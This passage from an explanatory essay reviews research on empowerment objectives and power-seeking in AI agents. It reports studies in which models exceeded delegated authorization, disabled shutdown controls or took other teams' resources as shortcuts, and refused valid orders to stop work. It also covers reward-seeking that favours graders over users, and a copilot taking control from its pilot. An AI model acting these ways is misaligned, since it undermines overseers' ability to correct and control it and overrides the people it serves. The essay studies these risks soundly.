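But a high score for an action shows that it changed the agent's likely future, not that it gave the agent more options. Suppose the site locked the agent out for good after one wrong password, and the agent got the password wrong a quarter of the time. Ignoring the discount, the wrong password would score log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the right one 0.42 bits, because being locked out is less likely. In the study, the agent could try again after a wrong password, so the mistake had little lasting effect. To detect a gain in control, one would have to compare the empowerment of the pages the agent can use after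 logging in with that of the pages it could use before.

The study shows even less about motive. Song and colleagues describe the credentials as being on a hidden page, but their standard instructions tell the agent that credentials are available and give the page's address. The task also required a login, so any competent agent would have used the credentials, whether or not it tended to seek access beyond what its task required. Adding tasks that don't require a login would be more informative, because an agent that logged in anyway would be acquiring access it didn't need.

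### Measuring control and training for it

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "empowerment maximisation" only for training a policy to use its control as fully as possible and to visit states that offer a lot of control. EELMA analyses logs after the agent has acted, and its result does not affect what the agent learns, so it is not empowerment maximisation in this sense.

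Training is an obvious explanation for high empowerment in an agent trained to seek it, but high empowerment in a language-model agent is harder to interpret. The agent may simply be good at its tasks, since succeeding at many different tasks requires actions with varied and reliable effects. It could also be confused, like Qwen on Reddit, or it could want control. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

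*PrivacyPeek* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution. It reports that ten language-model agents came across personal data outside the scope of their task at rates from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more of this data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Capable agents may simply open more files and pages, in which case their access to information grows with their competence even if they don't seek information for its own sake.

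Training an agent to maximize EELMA's estimate would also change what the estimate measures, because the agent could raise it by making a greater variety of mistakes, as the small models did by accident. Song and colleagues consider such training promising but warn that it could encourage agents to game the metric. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase the empowerment of the person it helps, rather than its own.

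### Tests of newer agents

No one seems to have published estimates of empowerment for the strongest current agents. Several studies instead count specific behaviours in models newer than GPT-4o. Some of them also check whether the agent needed to act as it did, which gives better evidence about its motive.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a series of jobs on a Linux computer. Another language model checked 2,800 tasks for actions that went beyond what the task required, such as creating an unrequested way to regain access. After human checks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6% across the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on later jobs in the queue without being asked, and Azarm and colleagues attributed much of this to hallucination.

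Some models also refused a valid order to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 60% to 70% of cases, arguing that the order was an attempt to trick it. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. The refusals could come from resistance to shutdown or from sincere doubt about the order, since either would produce the same answer.

A more direct way to study motive is to vary whether an action is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models used it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it didn't. When the rules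 forbade it, blocking the official procedure raised use of the shortcut from 4 of 210 runs to 37.

These comparisons suggest that the models mostly took resources or kept systems running in order to finish a job. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake should also have taken them when they were useless for the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their tests record behaviour and don't reveal a model's underlying goals. Models may overstep more often in other settings. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that four models exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks, though it counts a wider range of actions as overstepping.

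The most recent of these studies, *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), tests whether agents keep their options open when their task depends on it. It uses 60 short puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can be an irreversible step. In one puzzle, a parade dance needs a dragon head that someone probably forgot to load onto a van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photo that shows the head left behind. Looking at the photo first cuts the agent's chance of success from 100% to 30%.

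In the 30 puzzles with a trap like this, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful record in 28% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Zhang also tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which read it in 72%. The newer models seemed to understand the rule, since they played almost perfectly when reading was harmless and rarely expected a blocked change to work. When every record carried a reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, the newer models read the harmful one in only 1% to 6% of attempts.

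The puzzles are artificial, and Zhang drafted them with a language model, but they show that a capable agent can give up an option it needs because it doesn't think ahead. Failing to protect options is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't value them. DeepSeek Flash avoided the trap in 96% of attempts without a reminder, and in one reply it explained that reading a photo could only reduce its chance of success. It also read records that ruled out a change when the information was worth more than the change, which suggests that it protected options for the sake of the task.

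## What the evidence implies for pretraining agents without rewards

Pretraining gives an agent general abilities before it learns a particular task. Language models get most of these abilities by predicting text. An agent pretrained for control would get them by practising affecting its surroundings, and nobody would have to write a reward. Its safety would depend partly on how much of this early learning remained after later training, and there is very little direct evidence about that.

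### Who uses control objectives today

Control objectives are still mainly a research tool, and nearly all the agents trained on them have been simulated robots, game characters or points on a grid. Robotics may be moving toward other training methods. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot learning will follow the path of language models, with large-scale pretraining by imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Neither stage requires a reward for control, although developers could add one to the second.

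According to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), today's language models first learn to predict web text, then study higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning, and finally go through reinforcement learning across about a million environments. The methods he lists train a model to imitate good answers, give answers people prefer and earn rewards that a program can verify. None of these methods rewards control, but AI companies don't publish their full training methods, so it isn't publicly known whether any company also uses a control objective.

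Adding a skill-learning objective to a language model's training would be fairly easy. A developer could give the model a maths problem along with a random code, and reward answers from which a classifier can recover the code. The model would learn to solve the problem in recognizably different ways, which helps if only one of several attempts has to be right. It would control nothing except its own text. If the classifier instead had to recover the code from the changes an agent made to a computer system, the training would be much closer to the robot experiments, and so would the risks.

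### A test of empowerment as pretraining

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeking control prepares an agent for later tasks. The researchers scored every square in a grid by combining its empowerment over short and long horizons, trained agents to seek squares with high scores, and then fine-tuned them to reach a goal. Scores based only on a 32-step horizon were nearly uniform, because the agent could reach almost any square from any other within 32 steps.

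They also pretrained agents to make full use of the control available on their current square, without looking for better squares. Both kinds of agent then learned to reach goals with less data than agents that started from scratch, and the agents that sought empowerment needed the least.

Part of the benefit may come from position. Squares with high empowerment tend to be close to many others, so an agent that heads for them will probably find a randomly placed goal sooner. The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. The comparison between the two kinds of pretraining used REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms. Seeking empowerment first gave no clear advantage over starting from scratch with PPO, a more advanced method, but it led to faster learning and better final performance with DQN.

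### What later training could keep

An agent pretrained for control might keep some harmful skills, or a preference for states that offer a lot of control. It might also keep neither, if later training overwrites what it learned in pretraining.

Harmful skills can carry over to later tasks when designers train a controller to choose among existing skills. For example, the two-armed robot that pushed boxes out of reach was unsafe in almost every episode of those tasks. But this doesn't show what happens when later training changes the skills.

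There is even less evidence about a preference for control. Schneider and colleagues measured how quickly their agents learned to reach goals. An agent that no longer preferred control could produce the same learning curve as one that would return to high-empowerment squares as soon as the goal disappeared. No one seems to have published a test of which dispositions remain after fine-tuning agents trained for control.

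The same grid would be enough for a first experiment. After fine-tuning, researchers could give the agent two equally short routes to the goal, one passing through squares with higher empowerment. They could also remove the goal and see where the agent goes. For comparison, they could pretrain another agent on the same empowerment values shuffled among the squares. If only the first agent favoured the high-empowerment squares, its preference for control would have survived fine-tuning.

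Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2021 that the average occupancy of an ideal set of skills is the best starting point for the worst-case task, under an idealized form of adaptation that penalizes the agent for moving away from that occupancy. The better results from seeking empowerment in the grid were averages over many goals, so they don't conflict with this worst-case result.

In the four-state world, counting only final states, an agent at the theorem's starting point ends in the terminal state D in a quarter of episodes, because a later task might reward going there. If the task rewards all four states equally, the adapted agent still ends in D a quarter of the time. If D brings one unit less reward than the others, that share falls to 11%. Under this model, adaptation reduces a harmful behaviour only if that behaviour brings less reward than the alternatives.

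*Selection* works in a similar way in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its standard form is

Change in average trait = covariance(trait, success) / average success + transmission

The first term covers traits that become more common because they accompany success. Transmission covers changes in a trait as it passes from one round to the next. Suppose an agent fetches a key in half its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of attempts with the key and 40% without it. If training copies attempts in proportion to their success, and transmission is zero, the agent will next fetch the key 60% of the time. If the key makes no difference to success, the share stays at 50%.

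The paper tracked features inside a language model during reinforcement learning on school maths problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size varied. The Price equation accounted for these changes accurately. The result supports the general account of selection, but it doesn't show how selection would affect a preference for control, because the model was not an agent trained for control.

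If the same account applies, later training should weaken that preference where it lowers reward and strengthen it where it raises reward. Staying operational and collecting useful tools help with many tasks, so fine-tuning could reinforce both. A robot's habit of rolling might survive if the task rewards only distance. Behaviours that don't affect reward could also fade by accident, because all behaviours share one network and training one can alter another.

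The starting point can also decide which of several successful strategies an agent learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy the agent already uses often gets more reinforcement than an equally good one it rarely tries. Pretraining for control could therefore have a lasting effect without giving the agent a separate desire for control.

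### Design choices that change the risk

The most important choice is whether to train a policy to seek empowered states. Such a policy has a direct reason to avoid shutdown and keep resources. Schneider and colleagues fine-tune this policy, so any preference it has learned carries over to the later agent. With the method of Ji and colleagues, designers could discard the policy and keep only the skills, but any harmful skills would remain.

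Designers also choose which variables the agent is trained to control. Leaving a variable out, as Ji and colleagues did with health in Crafter, only means that the objective doesn't reward or penalize changes to it. A robot rewarded for controlling three cubes has no reason to protect a vase in its way. This choice also can't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, since a robot that is switched off can't control the cubes.

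Skill learning with resets can teach an agent to destroy things, since the damage doesn't limit its later practice. This is dangerous if nobody will repair the damage after deployment. Resets might also make an empowerment-seeking agent more willing to accept shutdown, if training counts the rewards earned after a reset. Even then, the agent might accept shutdown only while it expects someone to restart it.

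Constraints probably work best if designers apply them during pretraining. Safety critics and human feedback can keep an agent from learning some harmful skills, whereas later training may not remove those skills if the new task doesn't penalize them. But excluding a skill is a drawback if a later task requires it. In the idealized form of adaptation described above, an agent can never learn to visit a state that its starting policy avoids completely, because the penalty for doing so is infinite. Real training is more flexible, so an agent can still learn skills that were excluded early, whether they are useful or harmful.

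A constraint against excessive control is harder to write than one against collisions or falls. Designers can define a collision by its force and a fall by the robot's posture, but whether an agent has more access than it needs depends on its task and on what other people have agreed to.

### Maximizing someone else's empowerment

The last choice is whose control to increase. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that AI systems should maximize human empowerment instead of their own. People have different values, but almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more health, knowledge and wealth. A system that gave people more of these would not need a detailed model of what each person wants.

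Cannell argues that at least one of four statements must be true:

1. Instrumental convergence towards empowerment is false in realistic environments.
2. Approximate empowerment is not a useful motivation for artificial general intelligence (AGI).
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximizes.

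Cannell finds the first three implausible, which leaves the fourth. But that conclusion follows only if AGI has empowerment as its objective, and developers might choose not to use empowerment even if it is a useful motivation. He accepts that a purely self-empowering AI would be dangerous, and that people might be unable to tell it from an altruistic one by its words and actions alone.

As early evidence, he cites experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant tried to increase the number of states that a simulated leader could reach. The assistant opened a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside so that the leader could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with fewer options. It didn't know the leader's goal in either case, so whether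 it helped or obstructed depended on how far ahead its designers had set it to plan.

Several readers objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that pure empowerment always favours long-term options over immediate enjoyment. He suggests that an AI should learn people's short-term preferences separately and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title says "almost".

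This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can also have long-term reasons to give up options. On the earlier map of one-way roads, a patient traveller who prefers a particular town wants to settle there for good. An assistant that maximized the traveller's empowerment would keep them at the inn, however patient they were. This is a counterexample to Cannell's argument that planning for empowerment and planning for a person's values converge as the person becomes more patient.

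One reader pointed to an experiment with a lunar landing game. A copilot that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment took over and hovered, because landing would have left the pilot with fewer options. Cannell replied that the copilot helped at other settings and that the game is too short to be informative, because landing would be the more empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do afterward.

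That is a reasonable answer for the game, and the horizon also affected what agents did in the small grid worlds. But the reader's broader objection was that empowerment is not safe to maximize. If the right weight varies by situation, designers can't set it without knowing something about what people want, and the proposal was supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

People sometimes choose to restrict themselves, as when protesters have themselves tied to a tree. Another reader, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if someone decided after a very long life that they wanted to die. Cannell expects that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because most people would rather have their suffering ended than die, if they could. That claim about what people would want on reflection needs its own defence. An empowerment objective would penalise the choice to die whatever the person's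 reasons were.

A different objection concerns the formula itself. An AI could seat a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and use the output to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have enormous and distinguishable effects, but they could not choose sensibly among them. Mutual information doesn't reflect this inability, just as it doesn't with the scrambled lift buttons.

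Cannell discusses a similar flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure counts that money as already theirs. He suggests counting only the possibilities that an agent could realistically find and act on. This might also fix the problem with the box if the person couldn't break the encryption, but the measure would then have to include what the person understands as well as what their actions can cause.

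An AI might also increase a person's empowerment by changing the person. One reader asked how the formula would distinguish giving someone resources from brainwashing them to get better at acquiring resources. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could create wealth more efficiently by itself. That might make brainwashing unnecessary, but the objective still wouldn't forbid it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) makes a much narrower proposal. Its coding assistant is meant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The assistant doesn't need to estimate the programmer's power over the rest of their life, so it avoids most of the objections to Cannell's proposal. But because its scope is so narrow, we could infer little from its success about an AI that managed someone's money or health. An assistant that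 empowers its user can also disempower a bystander, so designers of systems that affect several people must decide how to weigh each person's interests.

### Varied tasks as another route to power-seeking

Leaving out control objectives may not be enough to prevent power-seeking, because training on many ordinary tasks could favour similar behaviour if that behaviour helps with enough of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

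For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practiced in up to 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are a thousand. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

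Researchers have mainly studied *reward-seeking* in this way. A reward-seeking model thinks about how its work will be graded and aims for a high grade. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate over strategies that earn reward without the model thinking about it, even if reward-seeking was rare at the start, as long as there were enough environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed, roughly following a power law.

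This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as the alternatives do. The toy model also treats getting better at a task as unrelated to getting better at reward-seeking, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore favour ordinary competence just as much.

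Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell whether the variety of their training tasks explains the different results.

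*Physics of RL* mentions instrumental power-seeking as another pattern that training could reinforce if it helped in enough environments. Even without a reward for control, an agent might learn to secure extra permissions or keep backup copies because these steps often prevent failure. It could then take the same steps in a new setting where they are unnecessary or forbidden.

Training for control rewards a policy for having more options even if it never uses them, whereas ordinary task training reinforces gathering options only when it goes along with success, and may discourage it when it wastes time. Researchers could test the difference by training copies of one model on few or many environments with the same total compute, then giving them tasks in which extra access is available but useless. They would also have to vary how often extra access helped during training, because a model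 trained on many tasks that never reward gathering access is unlikely to learn to seek it.
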